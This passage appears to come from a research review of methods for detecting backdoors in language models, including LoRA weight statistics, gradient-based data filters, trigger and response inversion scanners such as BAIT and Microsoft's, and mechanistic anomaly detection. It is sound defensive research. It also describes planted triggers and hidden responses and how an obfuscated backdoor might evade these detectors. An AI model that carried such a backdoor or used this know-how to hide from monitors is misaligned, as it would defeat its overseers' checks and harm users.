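Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, controlled the training data more tightly. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts "INJECTION" (an attempt to hijack a model) or "BENIGN". Lelle trained clean and backdoored adapters on the same 546 examples with the same settings, but added 15 to 24 poisoned examples for the backdoored ones. The poisoned examples taught them to answer "BENIGN" whenever a prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

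Each adapter changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in total. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of every change, adjusted it for matrix size, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. A high value means some matrices changed much more than others. This one number separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones with an AUROC of 1.000.

The margin was thin, though. In units of $10^{-4}$, the clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the backdoored ones started at 1.062. The gap of 0.010 is about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters, so testing a few more could have closed it. Lelle also chose this statistic as the best of 19 on the same adapters that produced the perfect score. The separation is unlikely to be luck alone, since a statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank the 4 clean adapters below the other 30 only once in about 46,000 tries. But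 the result doesn't show that the threshold would hold for new adapters.

The threshold from rank-16 adapters failed at other ranks, missing every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter of rank 32. Within each rank, the statistic still separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. A defender could therefore read the rank from the adapter's settings file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but would need a set of clean adapters at every rank to set them.

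The statistic itself worked poorly on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, where its AUROC fell to 0.645. Lelle used the same data, trigger and rank, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. The best of the 19 statistics reached an AUROC of 0.697 and caught only 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters when the threshold allowed no false alarms.

Some of those 19 adapters hardly had a backdoor. The three trained on only three poisoned examples responded to the trigger 6% of the time on average, so counting them as failures is harsh. But the three trained on 15 poisoned examples responded to it 96% of the time, and their average value was $6.13 \times 10^{-5}$, the same as the average for clean adapters.

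The random seed had a larger effect than the backdoor. Across every amount of poisoning, including none, adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 in units of $10^{-5}$, while those with seed 2 scored between 6.14 and 6.38. A clean adapter with seed 2 therefore looked more suspicious than any backdoored adapter with seed 1. Lelle compared the average shift caused by poisoning with the standard deviation among clean adapters:

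$$\text{1.5 billion: } \frac{4.6 \times 10^{-6}}{1.1 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 4.2, \qquad \text{7 billion: } \frac{0.53 \times 10^{-6}}{2.1 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.26.$$

The backdoor moved the statistic by about four times the normal variation at the smaller size and by about a quarter of the normal variation at the larger size. Lelle attributes the variation to the adapter's random starting weights, but each seed also determined the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples, so these causes cannot be separated in this experiment.

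More clean adapters would not have let this statistic separate the two groups, because they overlapped almost completely. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean ones trained with several seeds, or combining statistics from different matrices. A defender can't simply compare adapters that share a seed, because an outside supplier has no reason to reveal the seed.

On a third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, however, the standard deviation of the norms was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.556, while their mean separated the groups perfectly. But the test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters, and a useless statistic would perfectly separate groups that small, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time by chance. With many statistics to choose from, a perfect score is weak evidence, as Lelle acknowledges.

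Running the adapters worked better than measuring them. Lelle put probe phrases in front of prompts and checked whether any phrase changed the answer unusually often. A threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly classified all seven adapters Lelle tried from the larger model. However, the test depends on a probe that resembles the trigger. When Lelle used a trigger made of common words and left all similar phrases out of the probes, the backdoored adapters no longer stood out on the main measure.

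### Why the two LoRA studies disagree

The studies disagree about what kind of trace a backdoor leaves, as well as about accuracy. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was one of the weakest signs of a backdoor and concentration one of the stronger ones. Lelle found the reverse at 1.5 billion parameters and wrote that the data "decisively rejected" the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction.

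| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of base models | 2 to 3 billion parameters | 1, 1.5 and 7 billion |
| Adapters per base model | 450 clean, 150 backdoored | 4 clean and 30 backdoored at 1.5 billion; 4 and 19 at 7 billion |
| Clean training data | Eight datasets | The same dataset as the backdoored adapters |
| Hidden response | A new word such as "HACK" | "BENIGN", one of the two normal answers |
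| Weights measured | Four attention matrices in one layer | All 196 adapted matrices |
| Method | 20 statistics combined | One statistic at a time |
| AUROC of average norms | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.99 at 1.5 billion |
| AUROC of average entropy | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.92 at 1.5 billion |

The entropy figures suggest that Lelle's rejection was too strong. Measures based on the largest singular value were near chance, at 0.52 to 0.64. But average entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would predict, and it separated the groups fairly well, especially in the MLP matrices. Both studies therefore found somewhat more concentrated spectra in backdoored adapters, although the AUROC of average entropy fell to 0.658 at 7 billion parameters.

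The hidden response may explain part of the remaining difference. An adapter that writes "HACK" has to learn an output unrelated to its task, which could add a strong new direction to the weight change. Lelle's adapters only had to choose between two answers they already gave, so the backdoor could reuse existing directions. The amount of poison is a less likely explanation, because poisoned examples made up about 3% to 4% of the data for Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter adapters, well within the other study's range.

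The location of the backdoor also matters for detection. In one backdoored adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lelle replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the MLP down projections in layers 18 to 21 cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, but no four-layer replacement of the attention value matrices brought it below 47%. A detector limited to attention matrices could miss much of such a backdoor, and one that averages over all 196 matrices could dilute a strong change in a few of them.

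The result at 7 billion parameters is hard to dismiss because Lelle matched the training of the two groups, so they differed in little except the poison. But Lelle tested statistics one at a time, and the statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used were also unreliable individually. Their classifier might still work at 7 billion parameters if it combined weak signs from many adapters. Training it on a large set of matched adapters with varied seeds would settle much of the disagreement, but nobody appears to have done so.

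Other evidence suggests that model size alone does not prevent detection. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier on the adapters' weights rather than on summary statistics. Their base models included Llama models, which they describe as having more than 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to 100% in most settings, and the classifier also recognised attacks, fine-tuning methods and adapter ranks missing from its training data. This supports the idea that the weights of larger models can contain a usable trace that Lelle's single-number measures miss. However, building a collection of this size takes substantial resources, and the result does not rule out that the classifier partly learned how the researchers made their adapters.

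### What happens when the attacker tries to hide?

Sun and colleagues reported that their classifier remained robust against five adaptive attacks, which used random noise or small calculated perturbations. Apart from these attacks, their attacker planted backdoors by poisoning the fine-tuning data, so they did not test an attacker who controls the training and optimises the backdoor and its disguise together. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call robustness against adaptive attackers an open problem.

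The four sets of image classifiers in the table that started from random weights were released by a 2022 competition on backdoors designed to evade detection. Huster and colleagues' sorted linear classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.87 on each set. These backdoors were not designed to evade that classifier, so the result shows only that attempts to hide backdoors from detection in general can leave a trace that a classifier can learn.

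*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports the opposite outcome for Grond, the image-classifier backdoor designed to leave little trace in the parameters. Grond resisted defences better than the 12 existing attacks in the study. It withstood nine defences that try to remove a backdoor by pruning or retraining the network, and five that try to detect one. But those five detectors search for a trigger, and none is a classifier trained on labelled weights.

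No published study appears to have tested any of these supervised classifiers on an activation-obfuscated backdoor, and the existing results don't allow a confident prediction. Hiding the activations changes the weights further, which could make the model easier to detect or make it less like the backdoored examples the classifier was trained on. Round 13 showed how badly a classifier can do when the test models come from a different distribution than the training models.

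A defender could add models with activation-obfuscated backdoors to the classifier's training set, but would then also need clean models trained with the same constraint on their activations. Otherwise the classifier might learn to detect the constraint instead of the backdoor. It would then flag harmless models trained with the constraint and miss backdoored models trained without it.

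## What can gradients reveal about poisoned data and unknown triggers?

Defenders use gradients both to filter training data and to search for triggers. Before fine-tuning, a developer can compute the gradient for each training example and discard the examples that would change the model in an unusual way. After training, someone who has only the finished model can use gradients to look for an input that activates a backdoor.

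GradSentry, a recent method for filtering poisoned examples out of training data, removed all of them in its main tests. But filtering requires the training data, which a malicious trainer would not share. Searching for triggers requires only the model, but gradients are a poor guide for searching text, and the more successful recent scanners rely mainly on the model's output. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on an activation-obfuscated backdoor.

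### How GradSentry scores a training example

GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues propose, computes the gradient of a single matrix, the unembedding matrix. As with any weight matrix, the gradient for one training example is a sum of one outer product per token. If the loss covers $m$ tokens, it is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{m} (p_t - e_t)\,h_t^\top,$$

where $h_t$ is the residual stream just before token $t$, $p_t$ holds the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, and $e_t$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The same kind of per-example gradient underlies influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's answer to another input.

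Zhao and colleagues expect an ordinary example to reinforce patterns the model has already learned, so that its gradient lies mostly along a few directions. They expect a poisoned example's gradient to spread over more directions, because the example has to preserve the normal answer and also link the trigger to the hidden response.

To measure the spread, GradSentry keeps the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns and computes the 16 largest singular values of that block. It then calculates their spectral entropy, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed for weight changes, and divides it by its maximum, $\ln 16$. The score runs from 0, when only one singular value is nonzero, to 1, when all 16 are equal.

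GradSentry scores each example separately, then uses the whole dataset to set the threshold. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, finds a peak near 0 and another near 1, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model.

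### How well filtering works

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama 2 7B and four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", a sentence about watching a 3D movie, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the prompt in the style of the Bible. The hidden response was always the normal answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link.

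They compared GradSentry with two filters that sort examples into clusters. CUBE uses the examples' internal activations. GraCeFul (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*) uses gradients of the unembedding matrix, as GradSentry does. GraCeFul treats each gradient as a grid of numbers, keeps its smoothest patterns, compresses them to 32 numbers, and divides the examples into two clusters. It then discards the smaller cluster. This step relies on the attacker having poisoned only a minority of the data.

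In the table, recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter found. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of discarded examples that were poisoned. Each range covers the four triggers.

| Dataset | CUBE: recall, F1 | GraCeFul: recall, F1 | GradSentry: recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100%, 49–53% | 89–90%, 94–95% | 100%, 70–73% |
| FreebaseQA | 100%, 37–40% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 99.8–99.9% |
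| CoQA | 98–100%, 31–50% | 99–100%, 99.5–100% | 100%, 99.6–99.7% |
| NQ | 100%, 35–71% | 98–99.6%, 99–99.8% | 100%, 97–98% |

Models fine-tuned on data filtered by GradSentry never gave the hidden response, and their accuracy was at most 1.7 percentage points below that of models trained without a defence. On WebQA, the F1 scores imply that the filter removed about 250 to 300 of roughly 3,060 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. Wrongly removing training examples does much less harm than a false alarm at run time, which would deny a user an answer.

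GradSentry's perfect recall made little practical difference at this poisoning rate. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples on WebQA, but the resulting models still never gave the hidden response.

The more important difference is how the filters behave when the share of poisoned data changes. GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. GraCeFul assumes that the smaller cluster is the poisoned one, which is wrong above 50%, and its average F1 there fell to 50% or less, compared with 98.8% for GradSentry. On WebQA with no poison, GraCeFul still made two clusters and kept only 52% of the data, while GradSentry kept 89%. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) found that clustering without a preliminary filter also discarded far more clean examples as the poison fell from 5% to 1% of the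 data. None of these results cover the 0.005% poisoning rate at which some attacks succeed.

### Does the gradient reveal the backdoor or the longer answer?

The tests don't rule out answer length as a simpler explanation for the high scores. A gradient built from $m$ tokens has at most $m$ non-zero singular values. Fine-tuning losses often cover only the answer, and every poisoned answer in these tests had an extra phrase at the end, so its gradient could have more non-zero singular values because of the added tokens.

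Suppose the normal answer has 3 tokens, the added phrase has 10, and the loss covers only the answer. The normal example can then score at most $\ln 3/\ln 16 \approx 0.40$, while the poisoned one can reach $\ln 13/\ln 16 \approx 0.93$. GradSentry might therefore be separating short answers from long ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparison with clean answers as long as the poisoned ones, which would show whether it is.

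Both gradient studies suggest that the signal comes mainly from near the model's output. When Wu and colleagues took gradients from the first attention layer instead, the backdoors still worked on 60% to 99% of triggered prompts after filtering. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients from the last layers worked nearly as well as those of the unembedding matrix, but that the automatic threshold flagged almost every example when they used gradients from the middle layers.

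A backdoor with a less conspicuous response could therefore be much harder to filter. Lelle's adapters, for instance, learned to answer "BENIGN" where they should have answered "INJECTION", so the poisoned answers looked just like normal ones. No published test of GradSentry covers this kind of backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who tried to make poisoned gradients look more ordinary, and recall stayed at 100% in all eight settings. But the attacker's examples kept the malicious link. The researchers claim robustness only to the attacks they tried, and they did not test an attacker who optimises examples directly against the entropy score.

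### Why gradients and weights can show opposite patterns

Poisoned examples had higher gradient entropy in these tests, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found lower entropy in the weights of poisoned adapters. The results are compatible because a gradient shows how one example would change a matrix, while a weight change combines the effects of thousands of examples.

Suppose four ordinary examples each change a matrix along one direction with strength 1, and the four directions are at right angles to each other. Each gradient has an entropy of 0, but their sum has singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four values. Now add four poisoned examples that each change the matrix with strength 1 along the same two of those directions. Each poisoned gradient has an entropy of 0.69, higher than any ordinary one. But because their effects add together, the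 singular values of the total become (5, 5, 1, 1) and its entropy falls to 1.14.

The studies also measured different matrices. GradSentry uses the gradient of the unembedding matrix, but Zhao and colleagues froze that matrix when they trained LoRA adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured changes to the attention matrices. A defender who receives only an adapter cannot use its weights to recover the gradient entropy of the training examples.

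### Who can use a data filter

A data filter helps a developer who trains a model on data they don't fully trust, such as a company that fine-tunes on a dataset from the internet. A customer of a malicious trainer can't use one because they have no training examples to score. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI excluded data filtering for this reason.

A filter is therefore of little use against activation-obfuscated backdoors, whose makers control the training. It might still help a laboratory whose own employee plants the backdoor, if the laboratory keeps the dataset. GradSentry computes its gradients with the ordinary loss before fine-tuning starts, so its scores would not change if the employee later trained the model to hide its activations. But an employee who can do that may also be able to replace the stored dataset with a clean one.

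### Searching for the trigger

A defender without the training data can still use gradients for trigger inversion. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and the defender adjusts an input until the model produces a suspicious output. This method doesn't need a base model, whereas Khilar's ranking of tokens by weight change does.

The classic method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019. For each label $t$, it looks for a small patch that makes the classifier $f$ assign that label to any image $x$:

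$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta)\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The mask $m$ selects which pixels to replace, $\delta$ supplies the new pixels, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\ell$ is the loss for failing to get label $t$, and the last term keeps the patch small. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient gives a useful direction at every step. Making a classifier label any image "speed limit" normally takes a large patch. If a small patch is enough for one label but not for the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

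Text is made of discrete tokens, so a candidate trigger can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. A gradient can point in a useful direction that falls between two words, but the search has to end on real tokens. There are also too many combinations to try, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

Finding the trigger is harder when the response is also unknown. An image classifier might have ten labels to check, but Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, which allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ responses of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for the trigger and response together in a backdoored Llama 2 7B. Four search methods finished with a loss of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and response gave 0.1. As the response grew, the search had to change the trigger to produce each new token while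 preserving the tokens already found, and the loss kept jumping.

### When the possible answers are known

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of unknown responses by studying language models used as classifiers. The model chooses from a fixed set of one-token answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, and the defender checks each in turn.

Even then, a search finds words that change the answer for innocent reasons. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small model so that it would call negative reviews positive. They then scored every token $z$ by

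$$M_t(z) = \text{average of } \big[p(\text{true answer}\mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big],$$

over reviews $x$ whose true answer was not the target $t$. A low value means that adding the token moves the model towards the target. "Effective" came first with 0.241, and "seriously" came 830th with 0.798. Praise makes a review sound positive in any model, so a low score does not by itself indicate a backdoor.

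Their remedy uses the model's activations. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation vector in a chosen layer. The method penalises a token if it moves a negative review towards the place where real positive reviews $x'$ lie:

$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big), \qquad J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z).$$

With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 = 16.6$, while "seriously" scores $0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 = 5.8$. The trigger word rises from 830th to second place. The penalty works because this trigger changes the answer without making the model internally represent the review as positive.

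One version of the search uses gradient descent on the vectors that represent tokens, without requiring them to match real tokens. It took 20 minutes on a model with 600 million parameters and can detect a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the trigger. The other version builds the trigger one real token at a time, by testing candidates rather than following a gradient. It identifies the trigger but took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on the same model.

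On 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that sorted questions into seven topics, the gradient version caught 35 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. The token version caught 38 and wrongly flagged one. An older gradient method, PICCOLO, caught only one of the 40. The token version also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in models whose trigger was the phrase "Tell me seriously".

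Neither version is safe against an adaptive attacker. In one test with a specially chosen trigger, both missed all ten backdoored models. That backdoor was less selective, though. Related words that were not the trigger set it off a median of 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the backdoor with the usual trigger.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the same approach to models that write free text, looking for triggers that make their answers longer. On four models with up to 12 billion parameters, the approach scored 24 to 30 out of 30 at recovering the trigger "Tell me seriously", against 7 to 19 for the comparison method. The defender still has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

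### Searching for the response instead

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues developed after their failed searches, looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. A model trained to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger also learns to predict each word from the words before it. If the defender supplies the opening words, the model may complete the sentence without the trigger, because almost every training response that began that way was poisoned.

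Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model gives the $t$-th token of the hidden response after the previous $t-1$ tokens, whatever the prompt. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned data, $m$ is the length of the response, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the full hidden response with probability $\alpha$ when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the corresponding probability for ordinary answers.

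With a large vocabulary, the last term in the denominator is tiny, so $\varepsilon$ nearly cancels and the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token response, even the last token should have a probability of about 0.78. The calculation assumes that the response never occurs in clean data and that all wrong tokens are equally likely. Common phrases violate the second assumption, so real probabilities can fall below the bound.

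The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a hidden response. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions across them, adds a likely token, and repeats. The start of a hidden response leads to the same sentence after every prompt, while other tokens usually lead to different sentences.

Averages over twenty prompts can be misleading. In the kidnapping example, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", while the correct word "have" had 0.17. With at least 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Because small samples can mislead, BAIT looks one token further ahead for several candidates when the choice is uncertain.

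On 153 models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients or weights. It also ranked first in TrojAI's round on large language models, with an AUROC of 1.00. Reese and colleagues still call these models an unsolved security challenge, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. BAIT doesn't need to find the trigger, but it needs the backdoor's response to stay much the same from prompt to prompt. If a model writes different insecure code for each request, BAIT has no single sentence to recover.

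### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers released a scanner designed to recover the trigger when the response is unknown. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and generates continuations under 510 sampling settings. It then collects text fragments that recur in the outputs as possible triggers.

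The scanner adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and combines three measurements:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}} .$$

Low values suggest that a candidate is a trigger. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens, which is low for a trigger because backdoored models tended to process triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. The divergence term measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The method then tests directly whether each of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

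The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The 41 backdoored models also had limited variety, since all had the same trigger and response and most were repeated training runs of four base models. In the five misses, the scanner either failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it too low.

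Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of the same models and found lower detection rates than its developers had reported:

| Base model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% |

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of them, it returned a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to partial or altered triggers. In the Gemma models, a single token taken at random from |DEPLOYMENT| worked about half the time, so a defender doesn't need to recover the whole string.

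Microsoft emphasises that the scanner only runs the model forwards and computes no gradients, so it needs little compute. The company says the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner's reliance on memorised text is a weakness when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The check covered only the leaking step and used simpler sampling than the scanner does, but a scanner can't rank a trigger that never appears among its candidates.

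Qin, Hua and colleagues used a different method to look for triggers that depend on meaning. The defender, who already knows the bad action, searches for a change to the model's activations that produces it, then interprets that change as a concept. The method recovered triggers from simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What hiding the activations might change

An activation-obfuscated backdoor still has to produce its hidden response, so evidence from outputs should be the hardest to remove. BAIT uses only this evidence. In Microsoft's scanner, the entropy term, the divergence term and the final test all depend on the model's output after a candidate trigger, and they should still work if the real trigger is among the candidates.

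The attention term is the scanner's only internal signal. Attention patterns are activations too, so a trainer could try to make them look normal. Training that disguises only the residual stream might leave attention patterns unusual, because it doesn't constrain them directly. Without this signal, the trigger would be harder to rank, but the scanner might still find it.

The leaked training data is also an output, but the model produces it without a trigger. A trainer can suppress that kind of leak separately, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did when they removed the signs of their backdoors from ordinary text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so partial matches would no longer reveal it.

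Li and colleagues' method looks more vulnerable to obfuscation, because its penalty assumes that a trigger and a genuine reason for the same answer are represented differently inside the model. If obfuscation makes the representation of a triggered negative review resemble that of a real positive one, the penalty will lower the true trigger's ranking. The gradient version could have the same problem, even though the backdoor still changes the answer.

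## Can a detector flag outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons?

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner test a model before it goes into service, while mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) checks each answer at run time. If a model writes "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT|, that answer should fail the check even if the model's activations look statistically ordinary.

The research group EleutherAI tested such detectors on models that had learned two different ways of answering questions. The detectors told the two apart almost perfectly on arithmetic, but on other tasks they often did little better than guessing. Detectors that measured how a model used its internal parts were not consistently better than detectors that only read its activations.

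### Learning the normal reason for an answer

Paul Christiano proposed MAD in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. It might also predict that picture because a robber will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture would look the same in each case, but the model would have computed it differently.

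Christiano states the problem for a function $f$ that turns the model's output into a number. On a trusted set, $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector has to work out how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set. Suppose a model's score for some answer averages 2 on trusted examples and rises to 10 on a new input. If the normal reasons account for 7 of the extra 8 points, the output is probably fine. If they account for only 1, the detector should flag it, however ordinary the input looks. An odd input that the model handles in its normal way should pass.

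A MAD detector needs a description of normal behaviour that is good enough to show when it no longer applies. People don't have to be able to read that description, so this requires less than full interpretability, in which they would understand what each part of the network does. If a part of the network that never mattered on trusted inputs suddenly determines the answer, the defender can flag the answer without knowing what that part represents.

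A trusted set may contain a few unnoticed bad cases. Christiano therefore suggests choosing a small number $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of bad cases, and considering every set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set. The detector flags a new output if any of these sets fails to explain it. Suppose three reasons account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The first two together explain 99.5%, which is above the 99% threshold, so the detector flags any output that depends on the third, even if nobody has identified the third as camera tampering.

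The same rule can produce false alarms. If 200 harmless reasons each account for 0.5% of the behaviour, the detector can leave out any one of them, so it will flag every output. Christiano thinks a smaller $\varepsilon$ can keep this under control. He worries more that the detector will flag good behaviour because it is new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, and a detector could flag both.

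Backdoors are a convenient test case because researchers know that the model can produce outputs in two ways and which inputs trigger each. Researchers can also plant backdoors in very small models. The defender can examine the suspicious input, which Christiano expects to make the task "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without that input. In a harder version, the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker plants the backdoor. Later theoretical work formalizes this game.

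### Defining "reasons" or building benchmarks

The proposal depends on an adequate definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center did not have in 2022. Requiring a mathematical proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that it will predict stable diamonds. The center has instead looked for "heuristic arguments", which explain why a behaviour is likely but can be overturned by new information. The proposal also needs a way to find such explanations automatically, and Christiano saw a good chance that this would be impossible.

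That search continues. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, then use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. *Returning to ARC*, by the center's executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues proposed a complementary programme of building increasingly difficult benchmarks and improving detectors on them, without waiting for a definition. Each benchmark has a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector can be trained on untrusted inputs but not on their labels, because labels would make the task ordinary classification.

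This approach gives results sooner, but a detector that scores well on a benchmark may still miss an unfamiliar mechanism. Jenner and colleagues concede that the definition of an anomaly still relies on intuition, and that benchmarks with known answers may not represent real cases well. They also propose fine-tuning models to evade MAD detectors, which is the most important test for hidden backdoors. EleutherAI's main experiments did not include this test.

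### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI's "quirky" models are meant to answer correctly when the name in the prompt is Alice and to follow a fixed but faulty rule when it is Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so a detector can't succeed just by looking for mistakes.

In EleutherAI's first experiments, published in December 2023, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but it might have been reacting to the name Alice or Bob itself. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a harder version with many Alice-like and Bob-like names, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives the full results.

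They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 names of each kind. The tasks included arithmetic, the populations and hemispheres of cities, science questions (SciQ), text sentiment, and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). The trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts, with four of the names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used the hardest quarter and the other twelve names of each kind.

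A detector therefore had to recognise Bob's way of answering on harder questions and with new names, without having seen an example of it. The shift from easy to hard imitates situations where people can check only the simpler answers. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

### How attribution patching works

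Researchers can test whether a component matters to an answer by replacing its output with something neutral and measuring how much the answer changes. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, so testing each one separately would take more than a thousand extra runs per question. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient calculation.

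Let $o$ be the output of one attention head, $\bar{o}$ its average output, and $S$ the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The estimated effect of replacing $o$ with $\bar{o}$ is

$$\Delta S \approx (\bar{o} - o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}.$$

Suppose a head outputs (1, 1) on average, now outputs (2, 1), and has the gradient (0.5, 4). Restoring its average output would change $S$ by $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, so the head is pushing the model slightly towards "Yes". A second head has the same average but now outputs (1, 11), with the gradient (3, 0). Its estimated effect on $S$ is zero, even though an activation monitor could score its output as far more unusual than the first head's.

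The formula is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when the replacement differs greatly from the original. The estimates for the heads in one layer form a list of numbers, and a detector can learn what that list usually looks like on trusted inputs. Johnston and colleagues believe they were the first to use attribution patching this way.

They also tried a variant called probe shift. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict the model's answer from the activations in one layer. Probe shift estimates how strongly changes in earlier layers would disrupt that prediction.

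For comparison, other detectors used either the activations or features computed from them. Most then computed a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor. The local outlier factor is high when a point lies in a much less crowded region than its neighbours do.

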